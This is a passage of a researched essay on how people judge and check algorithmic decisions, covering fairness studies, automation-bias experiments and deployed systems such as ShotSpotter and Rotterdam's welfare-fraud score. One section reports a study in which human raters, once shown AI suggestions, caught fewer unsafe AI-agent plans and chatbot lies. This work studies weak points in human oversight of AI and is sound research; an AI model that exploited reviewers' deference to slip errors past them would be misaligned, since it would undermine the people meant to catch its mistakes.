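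A person's involvement can also make a machine's decision seem fairer than it should. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered a machine's rulings less fair than a human judge's. This gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if that person barely scrutinised it. White and conservative participants stopped seeing any difference, while among Black liberals the gap only narrowed.

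Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed process look legitimate. The reverse happened to Mara's label, where a person's hurried judgement was presented as a machine's. Both can happen in one oversight pipeline. The site could tell Tom that its system had detected a violation and then, after an employee glanced at the 0.86, tell him that a person had confirmed it.

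People may react differently to a decision that affects them than to one they only read about. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people who got an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. If that holds for content moderation, Tom would be less likely to complain about a removal by the system than about the same removal by Mara. Participants in the experiments on judges thought machines were less fair, but they were assessing decisions about somebody else.

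### Where people see bias

People often assume that algorithms treat everyone alike. Bonezzi and Ostinelli, in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), found that this belief makes people less likely to see bias in unequal outcomes when an algorithm is responsible. The effect occurred in both stigmatised groups and the general population, and it made people less willing to act against potentially discriminatory decisions. Jago and Laurin, in *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* (2022), tested in another seven studies whether people expect less discrimination from algorithms than from humans.

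In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. They explicitly told some participants that an algorithm had discriminated and others that a person had. The first study used a scenario closely based on Amazon's abandoned hiring software. In it, either a human-resources specialist or an algorithm gave applicants one to five stars. Participants across the studies included American and British adults and employees of Norwegian technology firms.

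People were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and colleagues say this is because people attribute less prejudice to an algorithm. That is somewhat reasonable, since a scoring program doesn't hate women. But the company chose to use the program, and an applicant who loses a job because of it is no better off than one rejected by a prejudiced manager.

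The companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did. This suggests that naming a machine as the decision-maker can weaken both credit and outrage, even if people don't think the machine is right. Researchers studying false authority who measured only outrage could mistake the weaker reaction for added trust in the algorithm's judgement.

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) seems at first to contradict this work. One of the researchers describes its nine experiments in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings after seeing useful information, such as star ratings, along with a photograph or name that revealed a person's race, age or sex. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings,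 and judged how much the irrelevant trait had influenced them. They saw more bias in the ratings attributed to the algorithm, even in versions of the experiment where those ratings were actually their own.

The researchers attribute this to a bias blind spot. People check their own decisions for conscious prejudice and don't find any, but they can judge anyone else's only by the pattern of decisions. Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in those of an algorithm trained on their own, so naming the algorithm as the source removed the leniency they showed themselves but made them no more suspicious than naming another person would have.

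In the last experiment, people were more likely to correct their own ratings when they thought an algorithm had made them, and the corrected ratings were less biased. A company could use this to help labellers like Mara spot their own habits. But a reviewer might not be equally critical of a score based on other people's labels.

Participants in those experiments knew that the algorithm had learned from people and which trait might have influenced the ratings. Knowing only that the algorithm learned from people may not be enough. In a hiring experiment with 716 people, *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) found that explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on people's views. The study didn't test anything as specific as telling Tom that contractors had fifteen seconds per message.

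### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared the machine with. Participants switched more for a trained algorithm than for a stranger, and Greek teachers corrected a machine's harsh marks less than a colleague's. Danish doctors gave a machine less weight than a familiar test strip, and participants who had rated Airbnb listings judged a machine more harshly than themselves. The same person could do all four without being inconsistent. The colleague is the closest comparison for Tom's appeal, because the employee who hears it will be checking a verdict that could have come from either a fellow reviewer or the system.

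People also seem to think that machines are good at some parts of a judgement and bad at others. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence* cites several works to support the idea that people consider algorithms more objective and neutral than humans. But many people doubt that an algorithm can understand an individual's circumstances. Hobson and colleagues describe a study by Lee in which people trusted algorithms and human managers equally to schedule shifts, but trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed to need human judgement.

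The Greek teachers had similar doubts. One asked whether an AI could take account of a pupil's absence through illness, and about three-quarters of the comments expressing reservations concerned moral or ethical blind spots of this kind. A person with these doubts could reasonably think an algorithm less prejudiced than a judge but also less fair, which would explain why people can see less bias in a machine's decisions without finding them fairer. The same person might let an algorithm count right answers but not decide whether a struggling pupil should repeat a year.

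The idea that people take strictness as a sign of competence doesn't explain why people resisted a lie detector's confident accusations in the study by Loconte and colleagues. One possible reason is that agreeing with the lie detector takes more effort, because it means joining in an accusation, whereas a teacher who agrees with a harsh mark only has to leave it alone. Another is that the teachers had a list of right answers, while the people judging statements had to rely on their own sense of who was lying. To separate these explanations, researchers could attribute the same accusation to an AI and to a trained human examiner, and vary whether participants have to endorse it or merely let it stand.

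## Experiments on people checking wrong machine answers

People who check a machine's answers miss many of its mistakes, including some they would have caught alone. The share they miss depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, crowdworkers caught 82% of typing errors in a set of emissions figures but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. Seeing the machine's answer tends to help people when it is right and mislead them when it is wrong, so their average accuracy can stay the same while they correct far fewer of its mistakes.

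### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias got its name from research on pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in high-tech cockpits in 1998. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes their definition, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice.

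For example, a pilot who misses a fuel leak because no warning light came on makes an omission error, and one who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false alarm makes a commission error. On Tom's site, a moderator who never opens a real threat because the classifier scored it 0.1 makes an omission error. The employee who upholds the removal of Tom's joke because of its 0.86 score makes a commission error.

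Aviation researchers also worried about people who trust automation too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (ignoring it when it would help). Engineers who studied accidents argued that an operator and an automated aid form one system, and that the operator's mistakes often result from that system's design.

Later research applied these ideas to medicine. One review found that clinicians abandoned a correct judgement for a computer's wrong one in 6–11% of cases. Another concluded that wrong computer advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so clinicians who got 20% of cases wrong without advice would get about 25% wrong with wrong advice.

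### Level accuracy, fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of people checking AI systems. The team collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowdworkers on 3,957 items. The tasks resembled real oversight work, such as spotting unsafe steps in an AI agent's plan, recognising when a chatbot was lying, and checking facts. The team chose tasks on which both people and models made mistakes. They used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer, so the main accuracy figures are for groups of three raters.

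Some raters worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of help. In the first, Anthropic's Sonnet model suggested up to three answers, each with a short rationale. Raters saw the answers in random order and weren't shown the model's confidence in them. The team hoped this would discourage raters from simply accepting the model's top answer. In the second, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

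| Committee accuracy, without help → with help | Suggested answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |

Sonnet alone was wrong on about 1,370 of the items. Committees that saw its suggestions got about 220 fewer of these right than committees that didn't see them. They also got about 190 more of the items Sonnet answered correctly, so overall accuracy barely changed. This result is bad for oversight, because a company that already has the model's answers gains little when people repeat the correct ones but is worse off each time they fail to correct a wrong one.

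Committees working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe agent plans. With help they recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, so the share they missed rose from about 10% to as much as 19%. They did better on the safe plans.

Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. In the lie-detection task, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, less often than if they had picked at random from three answers. Since the raters couldn't see the ranking, they may have found the wrong answer's rationale more convincing or been prone to the same mistake as the model. The other form of help often left people little to contribute. In a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions.

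Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they collected the three conditions in separate studies and had no record of random assignment. Only 11 people judged the agent plans without help, so the drop in recognising unsafe plans could partly reflect who those 11 were. Across all the tasks, greater ability in the unassisted group is unlikely to explain the results, because a more able group should also have done better on the items the models got right, and this group did worse. Assisted raters were correct less often when the model was wrong and more often when it was right, as we would expect if they were following the model.

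"Wrong" here refers to the answer each model gave on its own, which was not always the answer raters saw. In two of the factual tasks, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping people. This may explain some of the 26.3-point fall in accuracy on one of those tasks when raters had Sonnet's suggestions. In a task about when it is appropriate to treat groups differently, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

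The lost corrections were potentially valuable. If someone could always tell whether to believe Sonnet or the unassisted committee, accuracy would reach 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The team tried to get closer to this with rules that chose between the human and the machine, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for each still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Pairing a person with a model had more potential than pairing the two models, because people's errors overlapped less with a model's than the two models' errors did with each other. Raters lost much of that independence once they had seen a model's answers.

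### When objecting takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people object less when objecting takes effort. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

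Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This requirement made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Whether that matters depends on which error is worse. Suppose employees at Tom's site must write an explanation to overturn a removal but can uphold one with a single click. More wrongly removed messages would probably stay removed, even if the average accuracy of appeals didn't change. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that nobody can save work by agreeing.

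The idea that people accept suggestions to save effort came from survey research on people who check each other's coding of answers. That research gives three other reasons why people accept too many suggestions: they rely on first impressions, they go easy on sources they like or trust, and they expect a system to follow some logic. The team found no support for the first reason, since participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong checked later ones about as well as those whose first three were all right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no meaningful difference.

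Attitudes towards AI seemed to matter more. People who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, so some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts could explain the result.

Participants probably missed the hardest errors more from lack of knowledge than from deference. They caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors about how the rules define emissions. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without them.

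### How a suggestion becomes a human label

Developers often use pre-annotation, in which software proposes labels for people to check. When a reviewer presses "Correct", the proposal enters the dataset as a human-approved label. Unless someone also records the suggestion, the label looks the same as one a person worked out from scratch. Developers may then use the approved label to train or test the next model.

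A majority vote can make this worse. Suppose three people check each suggestion independently and each catches 31% of the rule errors, as in the emissions task. Each person then misses 69%, and the chance that at least two of the three miss a given error is

3 × 0.69² × 0.31 + 0.69³ = 0.443 + 0.329 = 0.771.

The vote lets 77% of these errors into the dataset, more than the 69% that one reviewer would let in, and all the reviewers approved about 43% of the errors that got through. Each person misses 18% of typing errors, but the vote lets in only about 9%. Adding reviewers therefore helps only when most people notice the mistake, and otherwise lets more errors through.

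Agreement between annotators, the usual check on label quality, doesn't reveal this problem. Beck and colleagues point out that studies have taken such agreement as evidence that pre-annotation produces high-quality labels, but the annotators may have agreed because they all saw the same suggestion. Beck and colleagues also cite evidence that mistakes in pre-annotated labels are more systematic than mistakes people make on their own, and systematic mistakes do more harm in training.

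If Mara's company displayed the classifier's score beside each message, some of the next batch of "human" labels would repeat the classifier's output. Much the same thing happens when annotators secretly use a chatbot, but here the company would have set it up.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Experts make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They worked alone first, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Their overall performance improved, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

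The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. It would be higher as a share of only the cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. But some experts would have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI, as people who label the same item twice often do.

The definition of "right" also matters. The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one kind of genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Suppose the true value is 22%, an expert first says 20%, and the AI says 34%. The expert splits the difference and answers 27%, which is on the wrong side. A standard measure of how far advice moves someone is

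weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer) = (27 − 20) / (34 − 20) = 0.5.

Averaging one's own estimate with advice is generally sensible when the advice is independent and well intended, though people typically move only about 30% of the way towards it. The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. The study calls this anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on a number one has been given, but an expert could reasonably give that much weight to a tool that improves the average result. Time pressure slightly increased the weight they gave it. It also made the overturned judgements further from the truth, but no more common. Other research on whether hurried people rely more on automation has had mixed results.

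*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists put 50 mammograms into standard categories after seeing a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists categorised 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones.

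Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Lahore, led by Ihsan Qazi, in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Half had access to sound advice from a language model on every case, and the other half had access to advice with errors planted in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

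In *When you work with intelligent machines*, Bihorac (2026) describes one of the planted errors, in which the AI suggested the wrong nerve disease and cited the result of an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never been given. A careful reader could have noticed that the test was missing. Bihorac also reports a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians were 11.3 points less accurate when they saw systematically biased AI predictions than when they worked alone. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

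### Judging before seeing the answer

One possible remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, its accuracy was 90% in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the fourth.

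Half of the participants gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer from the start. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering first didn't improve it. In the last block, the people who answered first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. With only 24 people in each group, a gap that large in one block would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so the trial is stronger evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

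The doctors who judged first gave initial answers that stayed about as accurate throughout, but by the end they were replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. They also became less confident in their initial answers. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, only 18 said they had noticed this.

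Their deference made sense given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree on 27% of recordings, and the AI will be right in 89% of those disagreements. A doctor who believed the 96% figure should usually have deferred to the AI, but that figure no longer applied.

The rate of disagreement between the doctor and the AI would have been a better clue. With those numbers, the doctor disagrees with a working AI on about three recordings in ten. If the AI is always wrong, this rises to seven or eight in ten, because they disagree whenever the doctor is right. An individual doctor may not keep count, but a hospital could if its software stored each doctor's first answer. Judging first might therefore help detect a faulty system, even if it doesn't improve the doctor's final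 decision. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect such faults, though they didn't test this use of first answers.

Other studies that varied whether the person or the AI answered first had mixed results. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about research on AI explanations, reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. More deference does not necessarily mean less accuracy, since the AI may be right. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 US physicians in which reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

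That trial also found that doctors' answers influenced the AI's. When the AI had seen a physician's three suggested diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of cases. When the AI answered first, all three matched in only 3%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges. A doctor who types in a mistaken guess may get it back as a second opinion and treat it as new evidence, like the reviewer who counts one flag twice. To avoid this, the software would have to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

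Another approach is to withhold the machine's verdict. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its conclusion. This seems more promising than asking people to judge first and then showing them a confident answer, but it only works when there is evidence to show. A search might establish the year of a treaty, but Tom's reviewer needs the rest of the conversation.

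### Doubting the machine and agreeing with its prejudices

People can defer to a machine's mistakes and still trust it too little overall. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, which is compatible with the mammogram study. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. If the doctor gives way in a random half, she rejects 40 correct recommendations and accepts 10 wrong ones. Researchers would report automation bias if they counted only the 10, and distrust if they counted only the 40. Simply telling her to be more sceptical would prevent some of the 10 errors but also lead her to reject more correct recommendations.

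*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, argues that clinicians often dismiss accurate suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a similar pattern in decisions about people. According to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, participants in that study did not generally tend to follow the algorithm, but they were more likely to follow its negative advice when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

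Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach then ran a hiring experiment in which 260 people reviewed scores that an algorithm had supposedly given to job applicants. About 60% of those who saw ethnically biased scores did not report noticing the bias when asked directly. They still changed more scores than people who saw unbiased ones, so some may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without seeing the pattern. People with more negative attitudes towards the disadvantaged group were less likely to notice the bias. So reviewers who share an algorithm's prejudice are a poor safeguard against it, even if they have no particular respect for machines.

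### Mistakes that began with people

Most of these experiments used mistakes made by software or invented by researchers, such as a mistyped emissions figure or a muscle test that never took place. They don't show how well people catch a human error that has passed through a machine, which is what happened to Tom. They also usually lack a comparison group that saw the same answers attributed to a person.

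Errors that a model learned from people could be harder for a reviewer to catch, because the reviewer may be inclined to make the same mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, committees working without help were right on only 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of those it got right. Some of the items Sonnet got wrong were difficult for everyone, but people and models also seem to share some weaknesses. For example, a reviewer who has learned to press "harmful" when unsure would have trouble spotting the same habit in a classifier that learned it from her colleagues.

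The catch rates may also fail to carry over to daily work because wrong answers were common in some of the experiments. The radiologists received wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms after the opening run, and the physicians in Lahore could meet planted errors in three of six cases. A moderator whose software errs once in several hundred messages has fewer chances to learn what its mistakes look like and less reason to expect one. The emissions experiment gives some reason to doubt that early experience changes how carefully people check, but it lasted only ten tables.

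Researchers could test the effect of inherited errors by training a classifier on hurried reviewers' labels and collecting verdicts that repeat those reviewers' mistakes. They would mix these with invented errors of similar difficulty and ask other reviewers to check them all, telling half of the reviewers that the verdicts came from software and half that they came from a colleague. They would also need a third group that saw the messages without verdicts, to judge how much the verdicts had misled the others.

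## Records from deployed systems: gunshot alerts, welfare scores and chatbot ratings

In at least three deployed systems, people's judgements reached others as a machine's output, much as Mara's did. Employees of a gunshot-detection company overruled its software in under a minute, a Dutch city fed caseworkers' impressions into a fraud-risk score, and OpenAI trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up clicks. People clearly acted on the output in all three cases, but we mostly have to infer whether they trusted it more because it came from a machine.

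### A firecracker relabelled as a gunshot

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that listens for gunfire in more than 140 US cities. Software classifies each loud bang, and an employee then checks the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The company that runs it, now called SoundThinking, aims to classify a sound in less than a minute. It sent its clients 291,726 gunfire alerts in 2021.

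The Associated Press's *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* describes the confidential 19-page manual for these employees. It told them to consider whether a sound had the rhythm of gunfire, whether its pattern looked like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they were completely certain. Compelling audio could override everything else. According to the manual, New York's police had asked for definite classifications, with no alerts marked "probable gunfire". Reviewers who followed that rule couldn't pass on their doubts, just as Mara had no button for hers. The manual says the rule trains them to be "decisive and accurate", but removing an option seems unlikely to make anyone more accurate. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics, told the Associated Press that some recordings are just a series of pings, and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

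One of these quick decisions became evidence in a murder case. In May 2020 Michael Williams gave a lift to Safarian Herring, a 25-year-old from his Chicago neighbourhood. Burke, Mendoza and colleagues report in *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence* that Williams told police a man in another car fired at them and hit Herring. Williams drove him to hospital, where Herring died. Three months later the police charged Williams with murder, although they had found no gun at the scene and their report mentioned no motive or eyewitness. Prosecutors had silent video of his car running a red light near another car whose windows appeared to be closed. They also had a ShotSpotter report that classified a loud noise as a gunshot.

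ShotSpotter's software had classified the noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and an employee had relabelled it. The employee may well have been right. Somebody did shoot Herring that night, and if the microphones picked up that shot, the employee corrected the software's mistake. Even perfectly calibrated software would misclassify one in fifty of the sounds it classified with 98% confidence, and ShotSpotter evaluates hundreds of thousands of sounds a year.

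The prosecution made a bigger leap when it inferred from a gunshot near the car that Williams had fired inside it. Microphones can't identify who fired. ShotSpotter said it had warned prosecutors not to rely on its technology for shots inside vehicles, and pointed to the small print of its contract with Chicago's police. But the company had prepared a forensic report for the case, and it later said the system can pick up such shots under "certain conditions".

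Williams's lawyers also alleged that a second employee had moved the noise's reported location about a mile, to the street where he was driving. This was misleading because, although the street address changed between the first alert and the later report, the maps and coordinates in both pointed to around the same intersection. ShotSpotter says the coordinates fell inside a large park whose official address is about a mile away. Both Burke and colleagues' article and ABA Journal's *Public defenders say modified ShotSpotter coordinates were used to implicate client* now carry corrections.

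Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence after the defence challenged it. In July 2021 the judge dismissed the case at their request because they had too little evidence. Williams had spent 11 months in jail. Herring's mother still believes the police had the right man, and she blames ShotSpotter for supplying flimsy data and then withdrawing it.

### Whether the reviewers improve the alerts

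In 2021 ShotSpotter said that its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time, and that it employed them for the 10% when they didn't. Tom Chittum, a vice president, told the Associated Press that data from millions of incidents proved that human review "adds value, accuracy and consistency". This is plausible. The company added reviewers in 2011, and one of its engineers later testified that they dealt with false alarms from a system that "doesn't have an ear to listen". The company likes to hire musicians and former soldiers and police officers, and trains them on hundreds of recordings of gunfire.

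The 10% figure doesn't show whether the reviewers reduce errors, though. Suppose they disagree with the software about 100 of every 1,000 sounds. Each sound either is gunfire or isn't, so exactly one of them is right each time. If the reviewers are right about 70 of the 100, they correct 70 errors and introduce 30, which leaves 40 fewer errors than the software would have made alone. If they are right about only 40, they leave 20 more.

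Finding out which is closer to the truth would require testing the system on sounds of known origin. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, said he didn't know whether ShotSpotter's software would do better with or without its reviewers, and that the company should run a validation study to find out. He had worked on a 2022 study in which every human listener was worse at identifying voices than a voice-recognition system. Recognising a gunshot is a different task, so that result is only a reason to run the test.

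The 90% agreement isn't independent confirmation of the software either. Until June 2022, reviewers could see how confident the software was, so some of their agreement may have come from following it. The company says it stopped showing them the confidence rating so they would focus on features more closely linked to accurate judgements. That was probably a good change, given how often people in experiments followed a wrong answer on the screen. The company did not tell the Associated Press whether the 10% figure still held.

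The company also reports an overall accuracy of 97%, which an analytics firm it hired has verified. But in a 2024 brief to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, the Innocence Project and two other groups noted that New York City's comptroller found evidence of a shooting for only 8–13% of alerts in the first half of 2023. Both figures could be correct, because police may find nothing after a real gunshot if the people involved have left and nobody was hurt. The unconfirmed alerts are therefore a mixture of real gunfire and false alarms, and the system's accuracy depends on the proportion of each.

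### Police reports as training labels

ShotSpotter's software also learned from human inputs. The company asks police officers to record shell casings, bullet holes and witness accounts, calls these records "ground truth", and uses them to refine its classifier. Clare Garvie, a privacy researcher at Georgetown Law, told Burke and colleagues that she was "kind of aghast" at this. Several experts warned that hurried officers might enter incomplete or incorrect data. According to the brief to the Pennsylvania court, most of the training sounds were of unknown origin, and some labelled as gunfire may have been something else.

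The company replies that the model becomes more accurate as it gets more police data, and that feedback on its mistakes helps to correct them. This is reasonable up to a point, because a shell casing is better evidence of a gunshot than a reviewer's opinion of a recording. The greater risk, as in the training experiments, is a consistent mistake. If officers who found nothing tended to leave an alert marked as gunfire, the classifier would learn to label the sounds behind those alerts as gunfire. The brief, which supports a defendant, doesn't establish how many labels are wrong, and outsiders can't count them because the company treats its system as a trade secret.

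Police have also influenced ShotSpotter's classifications more directly. At a 2016 trial in Rochester, New York, over a shooting involving police officers, the ShotSpotter engineer Paul Greene had to explain why an employee had reclassified a sound from helicopter to bullet. He said the Rochester police had told the company to. When the prosecutor asked whether this happened regularly, he answered, "It happens all the time", and added that the company trusts its police customers to be honest.

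The police may have had good reasons, such as bullet holes at the scene. But jurors who treated the reclassified sound as independent support for the police account would count the same evidence twice, like the reviewer who reads a flag and then a score based on it.

### What the prosecutors were trusting

Burke and colleagues report that ShotSpotter's alert was central to the case against Williams, so there is little doubt that prosecutors relied on it, but why they did is less clear. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, argues that police and prosecutors acted on the company's claims that its technology reliably distinguishes gunfire from other noises. Max was Williams's lawyer, so he has an interest in this explanation, but it may still be right.

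Suppose instead that a neighbour had told detectives she heard a gunshot, and her husband, standing beside her, had said he was almost sure it was a firecracker. The detectives would have known from the start that their witnesses disagreed. The equivalent disagreement at ShotSpotter came out in pretrial hearings, after Williams had gone to jail. Nobody knows whether prosecutors would have dropped the charge sooner if they had thought of the alert as one employee's opinion.

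They may also have trusted the alert because they knew a person had checked it. ShotSpotter is open about employing reviewers. When Burke and colleagues asked its chief executive, Ralph Clark, about possible errors in the algorithm, he called the details of its AI "not really relevant" because every gunshot alert has had human "eyes and ears on it". So a customer could trust the alerts because software produces them, because trained people check them, or both.

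It was much harder to find out how the reviewers worked than to find out that they existed. The public defenders' office sent several subpoenas for guidelines, manuals and scientific protocols, and says it received only the manual. The company argued in court for more than a year that even the manual was a trade secret.

Judges have not always deferred to the technology. In 2014 a California judge excluded ShotSpotter evidence because it lacked general acceptance among scientists, but three years later he ruled it admissible. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that a trial judge should have examined the reliability of ShotSpotter data before letting jurors hear it. The court still upheld the conviction because of the other evidence.

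### Caseworkers' notes in a fraud score

Between 2017 and 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to call in for checks. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it, and the city took over its development in 2018. Journalists obtained the model and reconstructed how it worked for Lighthouse Reports and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

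The model used 315 variables about each person, and 54 of them were based on caseworkers' subjective assessments. Caseworkers recorded their impressions of each person's attitude, appearance and ability to persuade others, and estimated how long the person would need to find work. Some of these assessments were written comments, but the model received only a 1 if the field contained text and a 0 if it was blank. A comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score as a comment saying the opposite.

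The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes would feed a risk score, or that positive and negative comments would count the same. A caseworker who wrote that a client needed smarter clothes might only have been helping a colleague prepare him for an interview.

The model thus used only the fact that a caseworker had commented, not the opinion in the comment. That fact could still be predictive if, for instance, caseworkers wrote more about people who worried them. But a comment didn't always raise the score. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* explains that people with poor Dutch were less likely to receive comments in fields such as "attitude". For one profile the journalists constructed, a young migrant worker with little Dutch, the lack of comments slightly raised the score.

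Some other assessments had a larger effect. The journalists changed the details of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam step by step to resemble those of an Iraqi migrant. When they added a caseworker's doubts about his job prospects, he rose 3,290 places in the ranking of 30,000 recipients. In the city's own evaluation, however, age was nearly three times as important as any other variable. Caseworkers' impressions clearly affected scores, but the published evidence doesn't show that they mattered more than everything else combined.

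The model's training labels also came from people. The city trained it on 12,707 recipients it had already investigated and labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The city had chosen some of these people at random and others through anonymous tips and checks on particular groups, so the data partly reflected whom neighbours and officials had suspected. Only 52 were under 27, although a representative sample would have included about 880. The model nevertheless gave young people higher scores because of their age.

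This training data also made the scores easy to misread. About half of the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients chosen at random. Suppose the data was otherwise typical. A score of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1 that someone in the training data broke a rule. Among ordinary recipients, the odds start at 21 to 79 instead of 50 to 50, so they come to

1.5 × 21/79 = 0.40,

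which is a probability of about 29%. An official who read 0.6 as a 60% chance of wrongdoing would have roughly doubled the true figure. This wouldn't have changed who got called in, because the city selected people by rank. It treated the top 10% as high risk and chose about 1,000 people a year on average.

The model was 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection, according to internal documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the city's evaluation for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city government's report on the project, describes a pilot of an earlier version. After checks, the city ended benefits or reclaimed money in about 40% of high-scoring cases, compared with 30% in a control group.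 It ended the benefits of 22% of the 151 high scorers and 9% of the control group. The model did help to find errors, but about 60% of the high scorers in the pilot went through a check that led to neither outcome.

### What Rotterdam answered

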